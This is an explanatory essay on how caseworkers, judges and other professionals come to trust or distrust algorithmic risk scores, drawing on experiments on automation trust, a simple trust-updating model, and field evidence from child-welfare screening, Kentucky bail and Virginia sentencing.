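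An experiment with Dutch police officers isolates the effect of agreement between tool and worker. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and asked where they would go to intercept the suspects. For each crime, a simulated AI system recommended one of two locations. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location police would find intuitive. Cash-machine robbers usually flee by motorway, for example, so the intuitive location was the one near the motorway. The researchers randomised whether each officer received the intuitive recommendation or the other one, and whether the recommendation came with a short explanation.

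Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 for advice that matched police intuition, with or without an explanation. For advice that contradicted it, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Of the two factors, only agreement with intuition had a statistically significant effect on trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it.

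The officers never learned where the suspects had gone, so they could not judge the advice by its past accuracy. They used their own agreement with it as one of the few available clues to its quality. The difference is modest, however. Selten and colleagues write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but even the contradicting advice scored above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment may understate the effect somewhat, because the researchers decided which advice was intuitive for police officers in general, and some participants may have disagreed.

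The officers also gave the system some credit for agreeing with them, which complicates the idea that workers keep all the credit for agreement. Trust can therefore rise with agreement as well as fall with conflict, and the long-run result depends on how large the two effects are and how often each occurs.

Evidence from job centres supports the same conclusion. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 156 counsellors in an EU country's public employment service. An algorithm rated each new jobseeker's risk of being unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep or replace the rating. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features of the jobseeker that had most influenced the rating, while those at three other centres did not.

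The explanations made some decisions worse when they displayed a feature that the counsellor believed should count the other way. For instance, the model tended to rate people with a college education as higher risk, which a counsellor might find hard to believe. Wan and colleagues think that such a feature draws the counsellor's attention away from the rest of the case. With only six centres, some of the difference could be due to the centres themselves. But the finding suggests that giving a reason can replace one source of conflict with another, since a counsellor who knows why the score is high has something specific to reject.

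*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes the opposite case, in a field experiment of the same design. Counsellors became more confident in their final assessment when the explanation listed factors they considered important. Similarly, in Douglas County, a matching score reassured the team about its decision.

In the uses that Danish caseworkers liked best, an algorithm would back up a decision they already wanted to make. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers, then interviewed and observed others in job centres. Caseworkers saw little value in an existing tool that predicted long-term unemployment. They were much more interested in advice that would help them persuade others, such as a manager they were asking for an expensive medical report or a jobseeker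 who was unsure about an internship. At the workshop, 20 of 21 votes favoured letting an algorithm advise on whether to begin with a gentle internship. That algorithm was imaginary, and the interviews revealed complications that the voting had missed.

Workers are more open to a score when they have no firm opinion. All four supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed, and some of the screeners, said that the score helped them in uncertain cases. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty home, because she worried that her own background might distort her judgement. The score may also influence workers more than they realise. A screener who claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the tool did so while a researcher was watching, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was high, but not high enough to make an investigation the default. Her response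 suggests compliance more than persuasion, and it is a reason to be cautious about any worker's account of how little the tool affects them.

### Whether the explanations were correct

The Douglas County transcripts also support a more charitable reading. The caseworkers were right when they said that the score left out the current report, as their trainers had told them. A tool without information about yesterday's injury or the new step-parent will produce some scores that a well-informed person should reject. It is also reasonable to be more suspicious of a source when it contradicts good evidence, just as most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 30°C while snow was falling.

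The caseworkers' explanations were less reliable when they went beyond the missing report. Caseworkers expected high scores for parents with criminal records, but the tool did not use those records. One thought a score was low because the family's history contained only a drunk-driving charge, but the tool would not have counted that charge either. The complaint about the parents who had been sober for two weeks also looks doubtful. The tool could not have used the current report's mention of alcohol, although earlier child-welfare records might have mentioned it too.

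Allegheny's workers had a similar mixture of true and false beliefs. They correctly thought that previous reports and younger children raised the score, but some still blamed public-benefit records, which the model no longer used. Workers also believed that reports naming more people scored higher. This was true of parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but having more children in the report lowered the score. These guesses were sensible given how little information the workers had, but a worker who relies on them will sometimes discount a sound score for a reason that does not apply.

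Even a correct explanation of a score may not justify rejecting it. The team that closed the case with a score of 19 was right that the family's problems lay in the past. But all of the tool's information comes from the past, and it is useful because past problems help predict future ones. To show that the score was misleading, the team would have needed a reason to think that this family differed from others with a similar past. The agency's earlier investigation might have provided one, but the age of the records alone did not.

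The strongest sign of bias is that in 207 referrals, no caseworker seems to have remarked that a score agreeing with the team proved little. The tool always left out the current report, so a caseworker who took this omission seriously would sometimes have said so. Lack of time may be part of the reason, because with twelve minutes per family there is little point in criticising a number that will not change the decision. Whatever the reason, the caseworkers thought about the tool's limitations almost exclusively when it contradicted them. Their picture of it was therefore accurate in some details but probably too negative overall.

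The transcripts do not follow the families after the meeting, so it is impossible to tell from them how much too negative this was. But some of the explanations could have been tested on the spot. In Allegheny County, workers sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an existing case, reran it, and saw the score go up. The teams in Douglas County could not run such tests because their tool calculated its scores once a day, after the office had closed.

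## How trust falls with repeated errors, and why it is slow to recover

A caseworker who looks for flaws only in the scores she disagrees with loses trust in a tool gradually. Her trust shifts a little with each case, so after a few hundred cases it depends on how much she lost with each apparent error and regained with each apparent success. Researchers have measured such losses and gains in experiments for more than thirty years. In most of these experiments, though, participants learned the right answer immediately, whereas frontline workers may wait years for it or never learn it.

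### Experiments on trust after errors

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with automatic controllers. A fault sometimes made the plant depart from the operator's setting by an average of 15 to 35 percent. The operators rated their trust in the system, and Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings.

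*Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) adapts this equation for fighter pilots and gives its coefficients. Trust, on a ten-point scale, keeps 57 percent of its value from one trial to the next and also depends on the plant's output and the size of any fault. Leaving output aside, one trial with the largest fault lowers trust by about 3 points. If the fault then disappears, trust on the next trial is only half a point lower than it would have been without the fault. If the fault stays, the loss grows to about 4 points and levels off.

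This is a fast recovery. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes the effects of faults as spread over several trials, a short time compared with a year of referrals. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding trials further back did not improve the equation's fit. So people can regain trust in a machine quickly when they can see that it is working again. These operators could compare the setting they had asked for with what the plant delivered, but a call screener has no similar way to check a risk score.

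*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, describes students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also raised trust in the aid even when that trust was unwarranted.

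*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on the subject, five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of the studies, participants used application files to forecast business students' performance on their course. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before the main task, participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, how accurate human forecasts were, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

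Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This was the worse bet, because the human forecasters' average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student forecasts and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline forecasts. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that tested it.

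Participants were much more lenient towards human forecasters. In the first study, seeing the model perform lowered average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts stayed close to 2.6 whether or not they had seen how inaccurate their forecasts were. When people were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

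Some of this loss of confidence corrected an overestimate. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen it perform guessed about 15, which was still too high. Their mistake was betting on the model less often, since it was still the better choice. But seeing the model perform did not always change people's choices much. Among participants in this study who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63 percent bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55 percent if they had.

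### Trust before the errors, and trust that grows

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, the opposite of algorithm aversion. They note that the earlier evidence was mixed. For example, people relied on friends more than on software to recommend books, films and jokes, although taste is a special case.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because many people seem to trust an algorithm until they see it fail. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, participants who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. An agency that introduces a score may therefore start with a good deal of trust, and it can lose more of it by promising too much.

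*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) also found that reliance on chatbots tended to start high and fall with evidence of errors. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the assistant spent the first four conversations arguing always for the correct answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half of the time. Across the experiments that told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent.

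Without that feedback, participants did not learn to tell the assistants apart. The unhelpful one persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent. So errors reduce trust only if people find out about them. A caseworker who doesn't learn what happened to a family can still conclude that a score was wrong, but she has to rely on her own opinion of the case.

Experience can also increase trust in a tool. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a record of good advice helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) mentions research in which experts came to trust a system over time while recognising its imperfections. Dietvorst (2020) argues in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people may also accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts. People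 do not always reject a tool after seeing it make errors, but they usually need some other reason to keep using it.

### Learning over repeated use

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tracked how 240 American adults' opinions of an AI changed from one answer to the next. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task. A simulated assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on trips and 90 percent on pictures. In every round, participants decided whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

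Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Their opinions also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task with a ten-point higher estimate began the next with an estimate about three points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on the new task was quite different. A caseworker might similarly judge a new tool partly by her experience with an older one.

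Individual estimates changed less evenly than the average suggests. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that 67 percent of estimates did not change at all after a round. Those that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule required. Estimates were more likely to change when the result was surprising, and somewhat more likely in the first three rounds than later. Some estimates may have stayed the same because of how they were measured, since people may not bother to move a slider by one point. Still, a worker's opinion of a tool may change in occasional jumps and stay the same through long runs of ordinary cases.

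### How far the participants resemble professionals

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and their decisions did not affect a child's safety. Many also had no more information than the algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants and the model worked from the same data, so a participant who preferred her own forecast was nearly always making a mistake. A screener who has spoken to the caller may know something the algorithm doesn't take into account, so she may be right to prefer her own assessment.

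Other differences suggest that professionals would react more strongly. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues' own participants seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this compares separate studies. A caseworker who has spent years learning to assess families has more reason to defend their own judgment than a student who has just made 15 forecasts about business graduates.

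The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to choose one method for all their paid forecasts, but a frontline worker can ignore one score and use the next. An error therefore need not make the worker reject the tool completely.

The largest gap is in duration. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* observes that most experiments take place in a single session. It cites work by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions, in which trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of the errors. Among the experiments described here whose number of rounds is known, the longest had 30, about three weeks' work for an Allegheny screener. It is reasonable to expect that errors lower professionals' trust too, but we can only extrapolate the size of the effect after 500 cases, and a model helps with that.

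### A simple model of accumulating trust

Suppose a worker keeps a running count of the cases in which the tool seemed right or wrong:

trust = (a + weighted successes) / (a + b + weighted successes + weighted errors)

Trust here means only the share of future outputs that the worker expects to be right. The numbers *a* and *b* describe her opinion before she uses the tool, as though she had already seen it succeed *a* times and fail *b* times. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, she first expects it to be right 80 percent of the time. Larger numbers in the same proportion would give the same starting trust, but each new result would change it less.

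The weights let an error count for more or less than a success. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a model of this form, with separate weights for a robot's successes and failures. If both weights are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for somebody who believes the tool's accuracy is constant.

Now suppose the tool is right in 85 of the worker's first 100 cases. If she counts every case equally, her trust is (8 + 85) / (10 + 100), or 0.85. If she counts each error four times, the 15 errors count as 60, and her trust falls to 93 / 155, or 0.60. She then expects the tool to be wrong in 40% of cases, although it has been wrong in only 15%.

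A colleague counts each error once but gives the tool only a quarter of the credit for each success, because she thinks she learns nothing from a score that confirms her own view. Her trust after the same 100 cases is (8 + 21.25) / (10 + 21.25 + 15), or 0.63. Undercounting successes therefore lowers trust by nearly the same amount as overcounting errors.

| How the worker counts | Trust after 100 cases | Trust in the long run | Flawless cases needed to return to 0.80 |
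|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and successes equally | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |
| Each error as four | 0.60 | 0.59 | 155 |
| Each success as a quarter | 0.63 | 0.59 | 155 |

The two workers' trust differs slightly after 100 cases because the starting opinion counts for more when a worker gives little weight to what she sees. In the long run, only the ratio of the weight given to an error to the weight given to a success matters, and it is four to one for both workers. If the tool is right with probability *p* and an error counts *r* times as much as a success, trust approaches *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). With a ratio of four, a tool would have to be right about 94 percent of the time to keep trust at 0.80.

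The Douglas County caseworkers questioned only the scores that contradicted them, so they could come to think poorly of the tool even if they never judged its errors harshly. Someone who looked only at their complaints might find every complaint reasonable.

Recovery is slow in the model even for a worker who weighs every case equally. Suppose a faulty tool is right in 60 percent of a screener's 500 cases in a year. Her trust ends the year at 0.60. The agency then fixes the fault, and the tool is right 95 percent of the time. After another 100 cases, her trust has risen only to 0.66. A colleague who joined after the repair and started at 0.80 has reached 0.94 after the same number of cases. The first worker needs more than 650 cases after the repair to get back to 0.80.

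Her arithmetic is correct, but her count combines two different tools, the one before the repair and the one after it. She would do better to restart the count after the repair. Whether she does may depend on someone telling her about the repair and on her believing them.

However, trust recovers slowly in this model because the model assumes that old cases never fade from the count. In Lee and Moray's equation, most of the effect of a fault is gone by the next trial. Real caseworkers' memories probably fall between these two extremes. They may forget most ordinary scores within a week but remember for years a score that led them to visit the wrong house.

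### Evidence that errors count for more

The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and the evidence for weighting failures and successes unequally at all is weaker than it first appears. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises several experiments in which failures affected trust much more than successes did. It describes trust falling sharply after one or two failures in a series of interactions.

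This kind of decline could occur even if workers gave errors and successes equal weight. In the model, a worker who starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 goes from 0.80 to 0.82 after one success and from 0.80 to 0.73 after one error. The error changes her trust four times as much because she already expected a success and learned little from getting one. To show that people weigh errors more heavily, an experiment has to account for what they expected.

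In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues compared results that were equally surprising. The odds that a participant changed their estimate were about 12 percent lower if the AI had been right than if it had been wrong. This is some evidence that people react more to errors, but the difference is small. It could also arise because people who already gave high estimates had little room to raise them. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news best described about a quarter of the series of estimates, but in simulations the method correctly identified such a series only 40 percent of the time.

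*Algorithm Aversion* provides better evidence of a double standard, because participants could compare a model and a person at the same task. They lost confidence in the model after smaller mistakes than those they forgave in people. They also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a machine to keep making an error that a person would learn to avoid. The belief is partly true of a risk score, which repeats the same error until somebody corrects or rebuilds it.

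Trust also changes differently from person to person. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) applied a similar model to 130 people working with an automated threat detector and found that their trust changed in three distinct ways, so one pair of weights will not describe everyone in an office.

There is less direct evidence that people undercount successes. The transcripts suggest it, but they do not measure trust, and the Dutch police officers gave advice some credit when it agreed with them. A worker can also have good reason to weigh one error heavily if it leaves a child in danger, because how much she relies on a tool should depend on how harmful its errors are as well as how common they are.

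### The hot stove effect

Distrust can last even when workers weigh a tool's successes and errors fairly, because it affects which experiences they have next. In 2001 the organisation scholars Jerker Denrell and James March called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. People repeat actions that have gone well and avoid those that have gone badly, so they correct impressions that were too favourable but not those that were too harsh.

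If 1,000 workers start using a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, and each gives it up after seeing two or more errors in the first five uses, about 263 will stop. The chance of two or more errors in five uses is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 26.3 percent. The workers' rule has some merit because it responds to the tool's quality. If the tool were right 90 percent of the time, only about 81 would stop.

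The workers who stop have seen the tool succeed in 41 percent of their cases on average, and they see no further cases that could raise that figure. The other 737 keep using it and gradually learn that it is right 80 percent of the time, including those who overrated it at first because their first five scores were all correct. If everyone reports what they have seen, the average estimate in the office is about 70 percent. That estimate is too low, even though nobody has miscounted or held a grudge, because the disappointed workers stopped collecting evidence.

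The sociologist Diego Gambetta observed in 1988 that deep distrust between people is hard to disprove by experience, because it keeps them from testing it. It can also lead them to behave in ways that make it seem justified. For example, a screener who expects a useless score may list household members less carefully, which may make the score less useful.

In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, suggested that a pilot who can do a task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers (quoted in Raeth and Reising). Frontline workers are in a similar position, since most of them can decide a case without a score and many did so for years.

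### When workers cannot switch the tool off

One objection is that the hot stove effect requires people to have a choice about using the tool. A screener in Allegheny County has to run it for every discretionary case, so she keeps seeing scores whatever she thinks of them. If the tool improves, she will see the better scores.

A worker can stop paying attention to a score that she has to display. She may glance at the number, fill in the required field and keep the decision she had already made. Her agency will record that she used the tool 500 times in a year, even if she seriously considered the score in only a few dozen of those cases.

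In studies of industrial automation, by contrast, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation more when they trusted it less, and Lee's fourth experiment had the same result. This closer monitoring gave operators a good chance of noticing an improvement. However, an automatic controller acts on its own and can ruin a batch while nobody is watching. A worker who distrusts a risk score can protect herself by ignoring it, because the score has no effect until somebody acts on it.

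The Douglas County teams still paid some attention to the tool, but they may have stopped noticing its successes. That would slow the recovery of trust, much as it does for the worker in the model who gives successes a quarter of the credit.

Even an attentive worker can't judge a tool's accuracy from its scores alone. A worker could see 500 scores without learning that 425 of them were right. Overriding a score can prevent the worker from finding out whether it was right, as completely as switching the tool off would, because the override changes what happens to the family.

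### Outcomes that workers do not see

Selective feedback means that workers learn the outcomes of only some decisions, because the decision itself determines which outcomes they can see. Suppose a screener overrides a high score and closes the case. She will hear nothing more if the child is safe, or if the child is in danger but nobody calls again. She may take the silence as a sign that she was right to override the score, even though the child may be in danger.

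If a worker follows a high score instead of overriding it, an investigator visits the family and may find no cause for concern. This outcome is visible and looks like a mistake by the tool. Needless investigations are therefore easier to discover than dangerous cases that the agency closed, so a worker who compares the two from memory will overestimate how good her overrides are.

Low scores create a different problem because the screener hears only about the errors. Suppose the agency closes 100 cases with low scores. Closing the case was right for 96 of the families, but four children later come back to the agency's attention after serious harm. If the screener applies the formula with equal weights to only the four cases she hears about, her trust falls from 0.80 to 8 / 14, or 0.57. If she counted all 100 outcomes, it would rise to 0.95.

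Selective feedback can also preserve trust in a tool. A judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score will never learn whether that defendant would have come back to court, so he won't find out if the score was too high. He will hear only about the people he released, some of whom had low scores and failed to appear. As long as he follows the tool, he could go on trusting it even if it greatly exaggerates risk.

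Without feedback, workers therefore tend to keep whatever opinion they already have. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study began by trusting the assistant, and many who got no feedback kept following it even when it was always wrong. Nobody seems to have run the reverse experiment, in which people begin by distrusting a good adviser and never learn the right answers, but by the same reasoning many of them would probably stay distrustful.

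Division of labour within an agency also makes a tool's accuracy harder to judge. In Allegheny County, the caseworker who learns most about the child never sees the score. Unless the county brings this caseworker and the screener together, neither can tell how often the tool is right. The tool predicts what will happen over the next two years, so each prediction takes two years to check. By then the screener will have handled about a thousand other referrals, or may have left the job.

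### Probabilities mistaken for errors

Even if these obstacles disappeared and a worker learned what happened to every child, she could still conclude that an accurate tool was usually wrong. According to figures from Wildeman and co-authors, a child with the top score of 20 in Douglas County had a 35 percent chance of removal, so about two in three such children would stay at home. A caseworker who reads a 20 as a prediction that a judge will remove the child will see that prediction fail most of the time.

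Suppose 100 children get the top score and 35 are removed from home. A worker starts with the same opinion as before, counts each removal as a success and every other case as an error, and weights them equally. The formula then puts her trust at 43 / 110, or 0.39. She has lost about half her trust in the tool, even though 35 removals is exactly what its designers predicted.

One case cannot show whether a probability was right. If a weather forecaster gives a 35 percent chance of rain, a dry day doesn't show that the forecaster is incompetent. Checking the forecaster requires looking at many days with that forecast to see whether it rained on about 35 percent of them. Similarly, checking a risk score requires looking at many children to see whether those with higher scores go into care more often, and by about as much as the tool indicates. In Douglas County, a top score meant at least seven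 times the risk of a score below 9.

The displayed recommendation can encourage the mistake. An Allegheny screener who sees only the words "high-risk protocol" has no probability to compare with later events, so it is natural for her to ask whether the family turned out to be "high risk". Whether a single family loses a child to foster care doesn't establish how high its risk was.

A high score is a recommendation to investigate, which can be sensible even if removal is unlikely. If the visit leads to help that keeps the family together, the worker will see a high score followed by no removal and count it as another failure of the tool.

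Even if the percentages are sound, a screener may know something that makes a particular child much safer than the group. To check whether she makes the right exceptions, she would have to compare outcomes for the high-scoring families she considered safe with outcomes for the other high-scoring families. She is unlikely to manage this from memory, since she sees perhaps a few dozen top scores a year and has to wait two years for each outcome.

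## Does a tool's influence fade with use?

If distrust builds up in an agency, its tool should influence decisions less as staff gain experience with it. Researchers can look for this decline in court and agency records by estimating how far decisions differ from those the same people would have made without the tool. They have followed three American deployments long enough to examine whether the influence lasted: bail decisions in Kentucky, sentencing in Virginia, and child-protection screening in a western county. It seems to have weakened in all three. But the studies measured decisions, not trust, and influence can weaken for several reasons besides distrust.

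### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and whether they must first put up money as bail. Kentucky has had some kind of risk score for this decision since the 1970s, but courts used it inconsistently, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). A 2011 law required judges to consider the score. Release without money bail became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, although judges could still decide otherwise.

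The law professor Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

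The law had less effect on how many defendants were released than on bail. If judges had always followed the default, every low- and moderate-risk defendant would have gone free before trial. Stevenson and Doleac found that the release rate for this group rose only from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The effect on bail was probably larger because some defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home anyway.

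This is good evidence that the law's effect did not last, but weaker evidence about the effect of the score itself. Kentucky's judges had known risk scores for decades, so the 2011 law added the requirement to consider them and the default. The comparison also spans several years in a single state, and the mix of people arrested may have changed over that time. In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its own tool with the Public Safety Assessment, so the later figures describe judges' response to a different tool.

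Judges may also have drifted back for reasons unrelated to the quality of the scores. Kentucky elects its judges. Stevenson and Doleac note the common belief that a judge risks losing votes if a released defendant goes on to offend, whereas few voters notice when a harmless person stays in jail. A recommendation can offer some protection, because the judge can point to it afterwards. Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions, found that recommendations change decisions by shifting incentives as well as by supplying predictions. A judge might therefore follow the default while the reform is prominent and abandon it once attention moves elsewhere, without changing their opinion of the score.

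The statewide average also hides large differences between judges. Some released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge released 37 percent this way, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time. The average could fall because most judges changed a little or because a few changed a lot, and only the second would suggest that something had happened to those particular judges.

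Many evaluations could not detect fading even if it occurred. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares defendants booked just before Travis County, Texas, adopted risk scores with those booked just after. Judges released more defendants without cash bail after the change. The short window isolates the immediate effect well, because little else changes within a few weeks, but it also means the comparison cannot show what judges did three years later.

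### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's record is much longer. In July 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. (Its pretrial officers use a different instrument.) The legislature wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25 percent of nonviolent offenders. Those diverted would get probation or another community sentence, though those facing prison might instead get a shorter stay in jail.

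The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years. It is a sum of points. Being under 30 adds 13, for example, and having five or more previous adult incarcerations adds 9. If the total fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet of the judge's paperwork had a ticked box next to the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who wanted the score itself had to look through the worksheets.

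Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed 44 percent of these recommendations for diversion. Virginia's judges must explain in writing any sentence that departs from the guidelines, and about 80 percent of their sentences comply. For a low-risk defendant, however, both diversion and the ordinary sentence counted as compliant, so judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a written explanation.

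The 44 percent does not measure the tool's influence, since judges would have diverted some of these people without any score. They diverted 16 percent of defendants who got no recommendation. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, with very similar defendants just above it. Those below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore changed some decisions, though far fewer than the legislature had hoped.

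Stevenson and Doleac then repeated the comparison for successive two-year periods. The gap in sentences at the cut-off was widest from July 2002 to June 2004, the tool's first two years. It was smaller in the next period, which began a year later, and in most later periods it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found that the share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell gradually between a 1998 pilot and 2017, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent in the later ones.

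The two measures support each other, but neither is conclusive. An estimate that is indistinguishable from zero may also be indistinguishable from the original effect. If the true effect had halved, for instance, a small sample could easily produce a range that included both. The share of low-risk defendants diverted could also fall simply because judges became harsher towards everyone.

Virginia raised the cut-off by three points on July 1, 2004, the first day of the fiscal year in which the tool's influence first appears weaker. Defendants near the new cut-off had slightly higher scores than those near the old one, and judges may have been less willing to divert them. Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected too few defendants for them to evaluate it, so it probably explains little of the decline. Still, it is a reason not to read much into exactly when the decline began.

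Some of the decline may be due to prosecutors rather than judges. About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agreed on the sentence in advance. The score was available during those negotiations. If prosecutors stopped taking it into account, the records would show judges imposing sentences that depended less on it.

The decline was prominent in the 2019 working paper, which concluded that judges seemed not to have found the tool useful. The paper's fuller discussion was more cautious, suggesting either that judges had tried the tool and found it unhelpful or that the tool had been more noticeable when it was new and the state was running training sessions. The abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), does not mention the decline.

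Stevenson and Doleac cite results from a statewide survey of Virginia's judges, which Monahan and colleagues published in 2018. Only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's score, and 38 percent said they relied primarily on judicial experience. Garrett and Monahan quote one judge as saying, "I also don't go to psychics."

The survey shows that some judges had a low opinion of the score, which makes distrust a more plausible cause of the decline. But it took place about fifteen years after the tool was introduced, so it cannot show whether those judges had ever thought better of the score. The remark about psychics sounds like an objection to prediction in general, which a judge could have had before seeing any scores. A judge who relies on experience may also think the score is accurate but irrelevant, for example because he prefers to be lenient with young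 defendants whatever their risk.

### Child-protection teams in a western county

The most recent evidence comes from a large county in the western United States that began using a risk score for child-maltreatment reports in December 2021. Its tool closely resembles Douglas County's and also does not use information from the current report. Teams of up to three caseworkers and a supervisor decide whether to close a report, send it for an informal assessment, or open a formal investigation.

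Because of a technical limitation, the county's software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the tool's effects. Their data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and include about 130,000 observations, each representing one child in one report. Vaithianathan also wrote the methodology report for Douglas County's tool, so she was studying a kind of software she had helped develop.

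The paper reports that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to pursue low-risk reports, and more likely to choose the informal assessment when they did pursue one. It found no such effect for higher-risk reports. The effects were modest and, according to the abstract, weakened over time.

The study's design is less clear than this summary suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the gap between morning and afternoon decisions after the tool arrived and subtracts the gap that existed before. But they contradict this when discussing the study's limitations, writing that such an estimate was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones throughout the period.

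After the tool arrived, morning teams pursued 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. The two sessions also received somewhat different reports, with more from medical staff in the afternoon, for example. Without knowing how far apart the two rates were before December 2021, it is hard to say how much of the later difference was due to the score.

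The results also depend on which reports are compared. The main analysis uses only 6,845 observations and compares reports for which the team consulted the score with reports for which it did not. With all the statistical controls included, consulting the score is associated with a fall of about 9 percentage points in the share of low-risk reports pursued. But supervisors chose when to consult it, and they may have done so for unusual cases. An analysis in the appendix avoids that problem by comparing reports by whether the score was available, using about 22,800 observations. When it was available, the share of reports pursued was only about 4 points lower for low-risk reports and about 5 points higher for high-risk ones. On that comparison, the tool also affected decisions about high-risk reports, contrary to the main conclusion.

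The evidence of fading is even thinner. None of the tables gives the effects separately for earlier and later months, and the discussion section says only that they "could be subsiding". This is best read as the impression of two researchers who know the data well that the influence weakened. The study doesn't give the figures needed to check how much or how fast.

Its most interesting finding is that recorded use of the tool rose over the same period, although conversations with staff had given Haim and Vaithianathan the opposite impression. If both trends are real, teams consulted the score more often while it affected them less. An agency that monitored only how often staff opened the score would have concluded that the tool was becoming more successful.

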